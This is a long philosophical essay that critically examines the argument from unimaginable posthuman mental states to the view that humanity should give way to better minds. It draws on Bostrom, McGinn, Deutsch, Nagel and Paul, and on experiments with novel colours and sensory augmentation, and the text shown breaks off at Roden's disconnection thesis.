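# Unimaginable Mental States, Posthuman Successors and the Regress Objection

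## The argument and its terms

Transhumanism is a loosely defined movement that emerged in the last decades of the twentieth century. Its supporters want to use technology to lengthen human lives, improve human minds and widen the range of what people can feel. Some of them suggest that there may be whole kinds of mental state that no human brain can produce, and that a few of these may be far better than anything in human life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, took this possibility as a reason to give people access to such states. Successionists go further and hold that humanity should, under some conditions, give way to better minds. This view still has supporters, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating an AI "Worthy Successor".

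The argument that leads from unimaginable mental states to the end of humanity has five steps.

1. There are possible kinds of mental state that no human can have or imagine.
2. Some of them are better than any human state.
3. Beings who have them live better lives than humans do, or count for more.
4. So a future containing such beings is preferable to one without them.
5. So humans should give way to them.

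In step 1, colour vision, grief and moral reasoning count as different mental "kinds", whereas sharper eyesight is only more of a kind that people already have. "Imagine" is also meant strictly. A state is unimaginable if humans cannot call it to mind or know what having it would be like, even if they can describe it from outside, as a person blind from birth can learn the physics of light.

According to the regress objection, if unimaginable better minds are a reason to replace humans, they are equally a reason to replace our successors, who will also have limits and may not be the best minds possible. The same reasoning applies to each later successor, so the argument provides no point at which replacement should stop.

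### Bostrom's case for the first steps

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) is the clearest source for steps 1 and 2. Bostrom argues that chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand what it is like to be human, including our ambitions, our philosophies and the subtleties of our relationships. Humans may likewise be unable to form a realistic intuitive picture of what a radically enhanced human would think or care about. He sees no reason to suppose that biology limits every other animal's way of living but not ours.

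The comparison with chimpanzees works because we know they lack something we have, and we can see that a chimpanzee's failure to notice the lack is no evidence against it. But the comparison can't show that there is also a gap above us. If there is one, it may be of a different sort, since humans can at least ask what they might be missing and presumably chimpanzees can't.

Bostrom makes a fairly modest claim about the limits that separate human from posthuman thought. He thinks we simply lack the brainpower for some tasks, such as visualising a 200-dimensional hypersphere or reading the whole Library of Congress with perfect understanding and recall. His argument does not need posthuman thoughts to be uncomputable, or posthuman concepts to be inexpressible in any finite human sentence.

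These two examples support different claims. Reading and remembering the whole library would be far more of something people already do, so it involves no new kind of mental state. The hypersphere is closer to what step 1 needs, because a mathematician can describe it exactly and still not picture it. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) comes closer still, suggesting that there may be emotions and other psychological states for which our species never evolved the neurological machinery. Bostrom compares us to children who hear adults talk about romantic love and cannot see why it matters so much, although children can grow up and find out with the brains they have.

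Step 2 relies on Bostrom's picture of possible lives as a space. He calls a set of capacities, together with the other general parameters of a life, a "mode of being". The modes of being open to someone with human capacities form one region of the space. Those open to someone with posthuman capacities form an enormously larger one, because such a being could think more thoughts, feel more emotions, make and enjoy more music, and live out more courses of life. He calls human life a "minute subspace" of what physics permits, and asks why anyone should suppose that this small region contains all the best ways to live.

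He adds a story about a tribe that has long lived in a deep, narrow valley and rarely thinks about what lies outside it. A sage climbs the ridge and returns to report plains, lakes, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores this land, the villagers could reasonably expect it to hold enormously valuable resources. By the same reasoning, the size and variety of the posthuman region are some evidence that it contains very great goods.

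It is some evidence, but weaker than the story suggests. In the story, the sage has seen the lakes and the villagers know what water is for, whereas nobody has observed what lies beyond human experience. If the things that make lives good cluster around creatures roughly like us, the space beyond could be vast and contain little of value. A bigger space should also hold worse lives as well as better ones, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman modes of being would be wretched. This doesn't undermine step 2, which requires only that some good states exist somewhere in the space. It matters a great deal for step 5, where humans would give way to particular beings whose lives might be among the bad ones.

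*Transhumanist Values* uses the example of Beethoven and Goethe to reach its practical conclusion. If they had stayed alive and vigorous until now, they might have turned into rigid old grumps, or they might have kept growing to levels of maturity that we can barely imagine. Bostrom says that since we can't rule out the second possibility, there may be something very precious outside the human sphere, and this is a reason to seek the means to "go there and find out". A serious possibility is enough to support this reason to explore. It is also a reason for *us* to go, whereas step 5 asks us to make room for somebody else.

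Bostrom comes close to step 4. He writes that we may favour future people being posthuman rather than human if the posthumans would lead more worthwhile lives, and that this reason would hold even if none of us could become posthuman. But he does not infer step 5. In the same essay he denies that transhumanism requires anyone to favour posthuman beings over human ones, and he objects to a new posthuman population replacing the existing human one.

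His definition of a posthuman, in the 2008 essay, is broader than the word suggests. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a posthuman capacity is a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any present human could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three general central capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
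- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as those for music, humour or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to people and events.

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. A woman who was as fit at 170 as she had been at 30 would qualify, even if she had never had a thought or feeling that an ordinary human couldn't have. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, does not qualify, because her vigour had declined well before she died. So showing that posthumans are possible does not establish step 1.

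A being can have unimaginable mental states without being posthuman. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a bat's sonar is unlike any human sense, and that we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can experience or imagine. If he is right, bats may make step 1 true, but they don't support the later steps, and nobody proposes that bats should succeed humans. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that some of these states are *better*.

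### Four concepts the steps rely on

Consciousness here means the felt side of mental life. Philosophers still use Nagel's formula, which says that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, something it is like *for* the organism. If you stub your toe on a table leg, there is something it is like for you and, as far as anyone can tell, nothing it is like for the table. A successor could have extraordinary abilities and still be like the table in this respect. It would then have no new experiences, so any part of the argument that depends on how good those experiences are would not apply to it.

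Intrinsic value is the value that something has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good because it brings them pleasure. If we go on to ask what is good about pleasure, at some point the only answer left is "it just is". Roughly, philosophers call something intrinsically good if its goodness doesn't derive from the goodness of anything else. Step 2 ranks unimaginable states above human ones in intrinsic value, so the claim is that they would be worth having even if they were no use for anything else.

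The same entry separates what is good in itself from what is good *for* someone. Being healthy is good for a villain, but one might still deny that a villain's health is a good thing. Between steps 3 and 4, the argument moves from the claim that a being's life goes splendidly for that being to the claim that the world is better for containing such a life. Many people would accept both claims, but the second needs its own defence.

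Moral standing, which many philosophers call moral status, is how much a being's interests count for its own sake. If kicking a dog is wrong partly because of what it does to the dog, and not just because it upsets the owner, the dog has moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* contrasts beings that have moral standing with a fingernail, which anyone may cut and throw away without giving a reason.

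Moral standing is separate from how well a life goes, but step 3 joins the two with an "or". On the usual view, a young person and an old person have equal standing and killing either is equally wrong, although the young person would lose far more. Bostrom uses only the first half of step 3, which concerns the value of a life, meaning how good it is for the one who lives it. He assumes for the sake of his argument that humans and posthumans would have the same moral standing.

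The second half, that better minds count for more, is a much bolder claim. It requires a standing higher than the "full" standing that people normally grant to every adult human, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a debate over whether a higher standing is possible. It may also require that standing rise with ability. That view would rank posthumans above us, but it would also give more intelligent humans a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent ones, as *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out about views of this type, and few people want to accept that.

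The fourth concept is a reason that can be outweighed. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and a stranger collapses in front of you on the way, the promise is still a reason to keep walking, but the stranger's need is a stronger reason to stop. You will probably apologise to your friend afterwards, which shows that the promise still counted for something. Bostrom gives an example closer to the subject. Mr Bloggs would understand more and stay healthy longer if he became posthuman, but he is deeply committed to Mrs Bloggs, who very much wants him not to. Bostrom allows that becoming posthuman might then be bad for him all things considered, despite these benefits. Similarly, a successionist who has shown that better minds give us *a* reason to step aside has not yet shown that we should, because other reasons may outweigh it.

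### Enhancement, transformation, coexistence and replacement

Talk of a "posthuman future" can mean four different outcomes, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

The mildest is enhancement, in which humans improve but stay within the natural human range. Bostrom imagines someone whose knee heals, whose memory sharpens, and who gives up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. This person can still talk to the neighbours, and one can recommend these changes without relying on any of the five steps.

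In a transformation, humans turn into posthumans and survive the change. Bostrom argues that for Mr Bloggs to become Joseph Haydn, he would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and it would then be hard to say that Bloggs had become Haydn rather than been replaced by him. Becoming posthuman could be less drastic. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if the change is gradual, if the person freely chooses each stage of it, and if new capacities add to the old ones while memories and relationships carry on. Growing up is a comparable change, and nobody regards it as a death. But the more foreign the new mental states are, the harder these conditions may be to meet, and a change that does not meet them starts to look like replacing humans one at a time.

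Coexistence means that posthumans live beside people who remain human. Bostrom's picture of a posthuman society allows for this, since he does not assume that everyone in it would be posthuman. Coexistence also satisfies step 4 as stated, because a future with both kinds of being would contain the better minds.

In replacement, successors exist instead of humans. They might be biological or artificial, and they might or might not descend from us. Replacement need not involve violence. A last generation of humans could live long and contented lives, have no children, and leave the planet to something else. Replacement through enhancement is easier to overlook. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* says that enhancement may make "us, or our descendants" posthuman, which covers two different events. We are transformed if we become posthuman ourselves. But if only our descendants become posthuman,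 and all of them do, then no humans will be left within about a century, once everyone alive today has died. This is also replacement, though the parents might not see it that way.

Step 5 calls for replacement, but steps 1 to 4 don't rule out the other three outcomes. A successionist therefore needs a further premise, either that humans who stayed would take up room or resources better minds could use, or that a world with only the better minds is better than a world that also has humans.

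## What makes a kind of mental state unimaginable

Step 1 says that the space of possible minds contains kinds of mental state that no human can have or imagine. People often put it as a claim about the size of that space. For example, *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, an episode of The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, introduces its guest, the philosopher Michael Johnson, as someone who believes that human experience is one tiny corner of a vast space of possible minds. He may well be right, but a vast space could contain only variations on kinds of state we already know.

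The word "can" is also ambiguous. You might be unable to imagine something because you have never come across it, because your brain isn't powerful enough, or because a mind like yours could never form the idea. Humans could overcome some of these obstacles without being replaced, so it matters a lot to a successionist which one applies.

### Candidates from near to far

The most familiar candidates are stronger versions of states we already have. Bostrom notes that our usual level of happiness seems to be largely genetic, and a posthuman might spend every day at a level of joy that people now reach a few times in their lives. A state can be too intense to imagine, in the everyday sense. Someone who has only had mild headaches can't really imagine a cluster headache. But a cluster headache is still pain, so it is only a more intense state of a familiar kind.

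Some cases will be unclear, because a large enough difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. One rough test is whether the person has already experienced a weaker form of the state. Someone who gets mild headaches knows that worse pain would be similar but more intense, whereas someone blind from birth has no faint experience of red to work from.

A new sense passes this test more easily. Some animals have sonar or can detect magnetic fields or electricity, and Bostrom adds infrared vision, the perception of radio signals and a sort of telepathy through transmitters in the brain. Any of these would bring a new kind of mental state if it had a feel of its own, but it might not. A soldier with an infrared camera can find warm bodies in the dark, but his experience is of a familiar kind because he sees them on a screen in ordinary colours.

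New emotions and attitudes are harder to judge. Many human emotions seem to be partly made of others. Nostalgia, for example, mixes pleasure with a sense of loss. A posthuman emotion made this way would be a new mixture of old kinds, and a good novelist might get some of it across to us. A new kind would need at least one ingredient that no human feeling contains. Nobody can give an example, since we have never felt one. Yet new emotions and attitudes are the most important candidate for the successionist's argument, because what we love, hope for and grieve over matters far more to how good our lives are than which colours we can see.

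Experience might also be unified in a new way. At any moment you probably have one field of experience, in which you see the page, hear traffic and feel an ache in your back all at once. Two minds might share part of such a field, or one mind might have several. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, expects some people to have engineered links to other minds within a decade or two. Every experience in a shared field could be familiar, and the arrangement would still be of a new kind. It may be harder to imagine than a new sense, since we imagine everything from a single point of view.

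Small changes in how experience is unified seem to happen. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* describes early interview data from people who received a familiar signal and an unfamiliar one at once. At first they often noticed one and then the other, but after training the two could merge into a single experience, which is a much smaller change than merging two people.

The furthest candidate is a property other than consciousness that some minds could perhaps have, one that matters in the way consciousness does but that we have no word for, like the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's unknown "property Z". If there is nothing it is like to have this property, then it isn't a new kind of experience, and there is no experience for us to try to imagine.

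### Three obstacles to imagining a state

The most familiar obstacle is never having had the experience. Nagel wrote that "our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination." If you picture yourself with webbed arms, flying about at dusk, you therefore imagine only yourself behaving like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the other standard example in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, which she hadn't learned from any of those facts. Philosophers still argue about whether she learns a new fact or only gains an ability, such as recognising red and calling it to mind. Step 1 doesn't depend on the answer, because on either view she couldn't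 imagine red beforehand.

Mary can learn what seeing color is like by leaving her black-and-white room, because her eyes and brain already work normally. To have a bat's experience, a person would need a new sense organ and probably new brain tissue, which would be much harder to provide. But the remedy is of the same kind, since a human who had the experience would then know what it was like.

Another obstacle is a lack of brainpower, and Bostrom's 200-dimensional hypersphere shows how this differs from ignorance. An ordinary sphere consists of all the points at some distance r from a centre, in three dimensions. The 200-dimensional version has the same definition with more coordinates:

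x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀₀² = r²

Anyone who remembers some school algebra can work out facts about a 200-dimensional ball. In a three-dimensional ball, about 3% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. In 200 dimensions the share is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. You can follow that calculation in a minute and still be unable to picture the ball. A much larger working memory or a richer spatial imagination might let you picture it, and both would be improvements to abilities people already have.

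The British philosopher Colin McGinn described an obstacle that is harder to overcome in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that the physical world needs explaining, but it would never arrive at the idea of atoms, because it doesn't perceive them. Even a perfect memory and a thousand years of study wouldn't help. McGinn believes that human minds are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness.

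Of these three obstacles, only cognitive closure would keep a mental state unimaginable however much humans were improved. New experiences would remove Mary's obstacle, and extra capacity might let us picture the hypersphere. Neither would help a cognitively closed mind, because its limitation is in the procedures that turn experience and capacity into concepts.

McGinn defines closure relative to a *type* of mind, so what is closed to one type may be open to another. If engineers rebuilt the way somebody forms concepts, the result might count as a different type of mind, and that person might or might not survive the change. Closure therefore means that a mind can't gain access through enhancements that leave its type unchanged, but it might if it were transformed into another type.

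McGinn's examples make closure look more common than it is. He counts a man born blind as closed to the experience of red, and all of us as closed to the experiences of bats. But the blind man has the same type of mind as his sighted neighbours. If a surgeon gave him working sight early enough in life, he would see red like anyone else, so his case belongs with Mary's. The bat is more arguable, since nobody knows how much of a human brain we would have to change to give it a bat's experiences.

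It is also hard to show that humans are closed to anything. McGinn's evidence on consciousness is that philosophers have long failed to explain it, which he admits is not conclusive, and that the problem deeply baffles us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that bafflement is the wrong sort of evidence, because we may be able to represent a truth without being able to grasp it intuitively. We might one day have the true theory of consciousness, with good reason to believe it, and still find it baffling.

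Their reply doesn't refute step 1, because step 1 is only about what we can imagine, and imagining something is much closer to having an intuitive grip on it than to having a true theory of it. But the reply removes much of the reason to think that any mental state is permanently beyond human *thought*. The cases we can point to, such as bat sonar, involve experiences that somebody hasn't had. They show that our imagination has limits, but leave open whether an improved human could get past them.

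### Attempts to extend experience

Researchers have begun to test the limits of human experience, and their most precise results concern colour. The retina has three types of colour-sensitive cell, called cones. L cones respond best to long wavelengths of light, M cones to middle ones and S cones to short ones. The L and S ranges together cover the whole M range, so any natural light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones. Under natural conditions, therefore, the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone.

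Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal artificially. They mapped a patch of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina and identified each cone's type. Then they tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared light while a laser delivered about 100,000 pulses a second, each aimed at a single cell. The subject stared at a fixed point and saw a small square of colour off to one side, a little under twice the width of the full moon. When the researchers aimed the laser only at M cones, the square took on a colour they named "olo".

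Five people made 222 colour matches in the study. In the decisive ones, they compared olo with light of almost a single wavelength, which is as saturated as natural colour gets. All the subjects had to add white to olo before the two matched, so olo must lie outside the natural range. When the researchers deliberately shifted the pulses so that each landed two cones away from its target, the colour moved back towards the laser's ordinary colour.

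The study had only five subjects, and three were coauthors who knew its purpose, although they didn't know which condition they were seeing at any moment. The researchers also estimate that only a third of the light the cones absorbed went to the intended cells, so nobody has yet seen what a pure M signal looks like. Still, the matches and control trials are strong evidence that the subjects saw a colour that ordinary light can't produce.

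It is disputed whether they saw a new *kind* of colour. They described olo with words like "teal" and "blue-greenish", and rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength light of a similar hue. In *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour*, Mollon (2025) says that olo isn't a new hue. He thinks people might get a similar effect without lasers by adapting their eyes to the complementary colour before looking at a blue-green light, though he says this needs testing. The vision researcher John Barbur, in remarks reported by Smithsonian magazine, calls olo a more saturated green. These objections don't undermine the measurements, but they do settle that olo belongs with the states we can try to imagine by intensifying a familiar experience, in this case seeing teal.

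A fourth dimension of colour would be a better candidate. People with ordinary vision can match any colour by adjusting three quantities, because they have three types of cone, while people with only two types need two. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (2024) cites earlier work in which adult mammals received an extra cone pigment through gene therapy and gained a new dimension of colour. The paper simulates this process in a monkey. The simulated animal at first still sees colour in two dimensions, but its colour vision becomes three-dimensional as its model cortex keeps learning. The same method gave a model with three-dimensional colour vision a fourth dimension.

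A simulation can show that a brain might learn to use the extra signal, but not what the new colours would look like. Animal experiments have the same weakness. Fong and colleagues point out that the squirrel monkeys given a third pigment *behaved* as if they had three-dimensional colour vision, which can't tell us what their experience was like. The researchers propose using their laser to attempt the same sort of change in people, who could describe the result. Someone who gained a fourth dimension of colour vision would see differences between colours that the rest of us can't see, and this would have a good claim to be a new kind of experience.

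Other researchers have tried to add a whole sense. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, gave nine people a belt fitted with 30 small vibrating units and an electronic compass, so the wearer always felt a buzz on the side facing magnetic north. They wore it all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day moving around outdoors. Five other people did similar outdoor training without a belt.

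Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. One said space was getting "wider and deeper" and now extended past what he or she could see. On weekly questionnaires, the wearers' ratings of their spatial perception rose over time while the controls' stayed flat. But nobody reported feeling a magnetic field, and the belt did not significantly improve people's ability to walk back to the start after researchers led them along winding paths.

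These reports call for some caution because the group was tiny and the controls had no dummy belt, so the wearers' expectations may account for part of the change. The results of a larger experiment are harder to explain by expectation alone. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023) trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks, then had them explore a virtual town, along with 26 people who had no belt. The belt group pointed more accurately to buildings they couldn't see, with a median error about 10 degrees smaller. So people can learn to use the signal, but it seems to give them a richer version of the sense of space they already had, carried by a familiar feeling on the skin.

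Brain implants could bypass the skin. In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) fed signals from infrared sensors into the visual cortex of adult rats. Rats that had already learned a visual version of the task typically learned the infrared version on their first day. Because rats can't describe their experience, we don't know whether infrared looks like anything to them.

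### From new sensations to new goods

Even if olo had been a completely new hue, as different from teal as red is, it would have added very little support to the argument for posthuman minds. Seeing one more colour might be delightful, but seeing colours is a type of good we already know. Step 2 needs states that are *better* than any human state, and nobody thinks that the five subjects now live better lives than the rest of us.

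Sensations can make new goods possible, though. In a retelling of Nagel's argument, McGinn imagines an intelligent bat named Tim Nigel, whose species hears only one pitch. Nigel works out that humans can hear many pitches and that this lets them appreciate music, which he can't do. Our hearing might seem to him like a minor extra sense, and he would have no idea that it had led to the string quartet.

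This is probably the best case for thinking that a new sense could matter a great deal. But music requires more than the ability to hear pitch. Listeners also need memory, expectation and emotion, and someone has to compose it. Many animals can tell pitches apart but don't compose anything like a string quartet. So if a posthuman sense did lead to some great good, most of the value might come from what posthumans made with it, and we can learn almost nothing about that from experiments on sensation.

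### The induction from simpler minds and Deutsch's reply

Since the experiments can't show that there are kinds of state far above ours, supporters of step 1 usually argue by induction. The chimpanzee comparison is one version. McGinn's version has more steps. Some things closed to a rat are open to a monkey, and some closed to a monkey are open to us. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the series ended with us. McGinn asks anyone who thinks humans can know everything to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons.

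In Levin's version of the argument, cells pursue goals of their own, such as repairing tissue, and together make up a person with "goals our parts cannot conceive of individually". If cells can belong to a mind whose aims they cannot grasp, perhaps people can too. This will persuade only those who already accept the strong assumption that a cell has something like a point of view.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the induction fails because the series contains a break. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", meaning that we can in principle understand anything that anyone can. One of his comparisons is with number systems. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, and Roman numerals are only somewhat better. But with ten digits and the rule that a digit's position fixes its value, you can write every whole number. A later system might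 be quicker to use, but it can't write any whole number that ours can't. Similarly, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

If human understanding has crossed a threshold like this, the step from chimpanzee to human was not one in a series of similar steps. A posthuman might think a million times faster than we do and remember everything, but it would have no ideas that are closed to us in McGinn's sense. We could make up for the difference in speed and memory with notebooks, computers and enough time.

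Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computation to understanding. Computer scientists have a precise account of what makes a machine universal, but nobody has an equally precise account of explanation, so it is hard to tell whether humans have crossed the threshold or have merely come further than chimpanzees. McGinn would say that our minds must work on *some* principles, and that we need an argument before assuming that minds working on those principles can solve every problem we can pose. Still, Deutsch gives a reason to doubt that the series simply continues upwards, and McGinn's examples of rats and monkeys don't undermine it, since neither animal can do science.

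Deutsch's claim is about explanation, however, while step 1 is about experience. Mary has every physical explanation of colour vision and still doesn't know what red looks like. A universal explainer could likewise have every physical explanation of many posthuman feelings and still not know what they feel like.

McGinn has an argument that would close this gap. He says that if we understood how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, we would have to understand what those experiences are like, because they are part of what the theory explains. He concludes that since we can't know what they are like, we can't have the theory. Someone who agreed with Deutsch could reverse the argument and say that since we can have the theory, we can come to know what it is like to be a bat. That is hard to believe, and the mistake is more likely in the premise both arguments share, that having the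 theory requires knowing what the experiences are like. We can understand how a drug causes nausea without feeling sick. Similarly, we could know which brain processes produce an experience, and how that experience resembles and differs from others, without being able to imagine it.

So step 1 could be true even if Deutsch is entirely right about explanation. But his view would make step 1 much less useful to a successionist. If humans can understand how any mental state arises, they can in principle also work out what to change in their own brains to have it, and the remaining question would be whether they could survive those changes.

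## Whether goods nobody can imagine give reasons now

Suppose step 1 is true, and some kinds of mental state are beyond any human imagination. Step 2 adds that a few of them are better than anything in human life. We would normally check a claim like that by trying both things or asking someone who has, but nobody can do either here. So even if step 2 is true, it isn't obvious that it gives anyone alive today a reason to act.

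### A test with no judge

John Stuart Mill proposed the best-known way of ranking pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel a duty to. Mill also claimed that some pleasures outrank any amount of lesser ones, but the test doesn't depend on this. He argued that a pig who thinks its own life is better than that of Socrates knows only its own kind of life, while Socrates knows both kinds.

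Strictly speaking, Socrates doesn't know both lives, because he has never been a pig. But he has eaten when hungry and slept when tired, and Mill assumes this is close enough to a pig's experience. Mill's test works when the judge's own experience overlaps with both lives being compared.

No human experience overlaps with an unimaginable state, so in the comparison between Socrates and the pig, we may be in the pig's position. But like the comparison with chimpanzees, this doesn't show that any being stands to us as Socrates stands to the pig.

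A posthuman wouldn't automatically qualify as a judge either. One that had never been human might know as little about human friendship as we know about what it is like to perceive by sonar. The ideal judge would have started out human, kept the old capacities and gained new ones. No such person exists, so we can't currently apply Mill's test, but that doesn't mean the human pleasures are just as good.

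### An imaginary witness

In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece of fiction, a present-day human receives a letter from a possible future self. The letter writer has read all our libraries and has experienced human life in slums, palaces, farms and offices, and so could claim to be the missing judge who knows both human and posthuman life.

The writer asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, perhaps in love or in a conversation on a terrace at night, and says it is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the actual sun. Even "bliss" and "delight" are the wrong words, because they describe human experience, and what the writer has is "not more of what you have". The writer is claiming a difference in kind, as step 2 requires.

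In one passage, the writer argues from how quickly our best moments fade. Within an hour, ordinary life begins to settle on them like soot, and soon we can hardly believe life was ever so good. If people can't keep hold of a joy they have felt, they shouldn't put much trust in their sense that nothing could be much better. This seems right. But the writer adds that we also forget how bad life can be at its worst, so we should be equally slow to assume we know how bad things can get.

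The letter has weaknesses as testimony. Its writer is fictional and, even within the fiction, has a stake in the outcome, since the inhabitants of Utopia will exist only if present humans create them. A more serious problem is that any mind engineered to be contented would write much the same letter. If a company could rewire its warehouse staff to adore packing boxes, they would sincerely recommend the procedure to everyone they met, but few of us would take this as proof that packing boxes is the best life there is.

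The letter's practical advice is easier to assess. Its writer says that readers don't have to understand posthuman feelings, only to keep in mind what is possible within human life and proceed from there one step at a time. The writer tells them to make life secure against disease and ageing first, and also to expand their minds and raise their well-being. Most people can already see the point of these aims, so the letter's best reasons for starting are goods we can imagine, with unimaginable goods as a possible later reward.

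### Values you could have without knowing it

Bostrom has a more theoretical account of how a good we can't imagine could still matter to us. He borrows it from David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), first published in 1989. In Bostrom's version, your values are the things you would want to want if you were "perfectly acquainted" with them and could think about them with complete clarity.

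The double "want" excludes unwelcome cravings. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't, so his craving doesn't make smoking one of his values. Being "perfectly acquainted" with something involves knowing what it is like as well as facts about it.

The theory is "dispositional" because it appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even in the cupboard, because it would break if you dropped it. Similarly, you might be disposed to value something you have never come across. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, takes an example from Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who criticizes radical enhancement. A man likes music but doesn't know Bach's Mass in B minor. If he would enjoy it once he knew it, the Mass may already be among his musical values.

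Bostrom suggests that some posthuman goods could be like the Mass. They might be values for us now, even though we don't want them or even want to want them, because we lack the senses and brainpower to get to know them. Exploring posthuman life would then mean following our own values further, not giving them up for alien ones.

He claims only that this *may* be so, and he isn't entitled to claim more. Lewis's theory gives the conditions a posthuman good would have to meet to count as ours. It doesn't show that any such good exists, so it adds no evidence for step 2.

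Comparing posthuman goods to the Mass also has a problem. The music lover can listen to Bach with the ears and brain he already has, but he might need part of his brain rebuilt before he could experience a posthuman emotion. You can find out whether a wine glass is fragile by dropping it, but if you had to turn it into steel first, you would learn about steel instead. Similarly, we might learn very little from the rebuilt man's delight about what the original man was disposed to value.

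How much this matters depends on what the surgeons change. If they only gave a deaf woman hearing, her loyalties and temperament would stay much as they were, and any love of music that followed would reflect something about her. A new sense might work like that, but a new emotion probably wouldn't, because emotions partly consist of wanting things. Grief includes longing for someone, and anger usually includes a wish to hit back, so giving a person a new emotion means giving them new wants. Emotions and attitudes are the posthuman states most likely to greatly affect how good a life is, and they are also the ones where Lewis's theory helps Bostrom least.

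Agar's own objection, which Vaccari endorses, is that full acquaintance can take values away as well as add them, and can add some very odd ones. Posthumans with a powerful sense of smell might savour dog excrement. Hardly anyone would conclude that this pleasure is already one of our values, or that we should alter our children to share it. Bostrom might answer that we wouldn't *want* to want such a pleasure, however much we enjoyed it. That is probably true of us, but posthumans who had enjoyed the smell all their lives might see nothing wrong with it. The answer therefore works only if we judge by our present standards, and Bostrom's idea was that those standards come from minds too limited to appreciate everything of value.

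Lewis defines values by what "we" would be disposed to value, and the publisher's summary of the paper lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions it raises. Something can be a value for one person but not for another. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. After a week with some posthuman emotion, one volunteer might beg to keep it and another might beg to have it removed. Bostrom's wording refers to "you", so the emotion would be a value only for the first volunteer. This fits with letting people choose for themselves, but not with the claim that humanity as a whole has a reason to make way for posthuman successors. Even the first volunteer's wish to keep the emotion doesn't imply that she would want somebody else to have it in her place.

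### When the experience changes the person choosing

The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined a more ordinary version of this difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Others change what you care about. Having a first child often does both. Paul also imagines that you get a single chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you it's wonderful and you can't understand until you try. But becoming a vampire has changed what they like, so it's hard to know how much their enthusiasm should count for you.

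People usually make a big decision by picturing each outcome, asking how much they would value it and allowing for how likely it is. Paul argues that this method fails when an experience is transformative, because you can't picture the outcome and must choose whether to judge it by your current preferences or the ones you would end up with.

A common reply is that what matters is evidence about how good or bad a state is, and that testimony and statistics can provide some of it when imagination fails. If you have never had a kidney stone, you may be unable to imagine the pain, but you still have an excellent reason to avoid one, because people who have had them agree that they are terrible. Posthuman states pose a further problem because nobody has come back from one to describe it, whereas prospective parents can talk to millions of other parents, and even Paul's reluctant human can talk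 to vampires.

Paul thinks that people facing such a choice can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. This is close to Bostrom's reason for wanting to "go there and find out". Someone can have this reason today because it requires only curiosity. But people without that curiosity don't have the reason, and humans who were replaced by successors would discover nothing.

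### Roden's case for making posthumans in order to judge them

In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, uses our ignorance as an argument for creating posthumans. He defines "posthuman" differently from Bostrom. His definition begins with the "Wide Human", a network of people and everything that both depends on them and helps keep the network running, such as cities, farm animals and mobile phones. A descendant of this network becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave and to function and reproduce on its own, which Roden calls a disconnection. The descendants could be machines, and the definition doesn't require them to be better than us.

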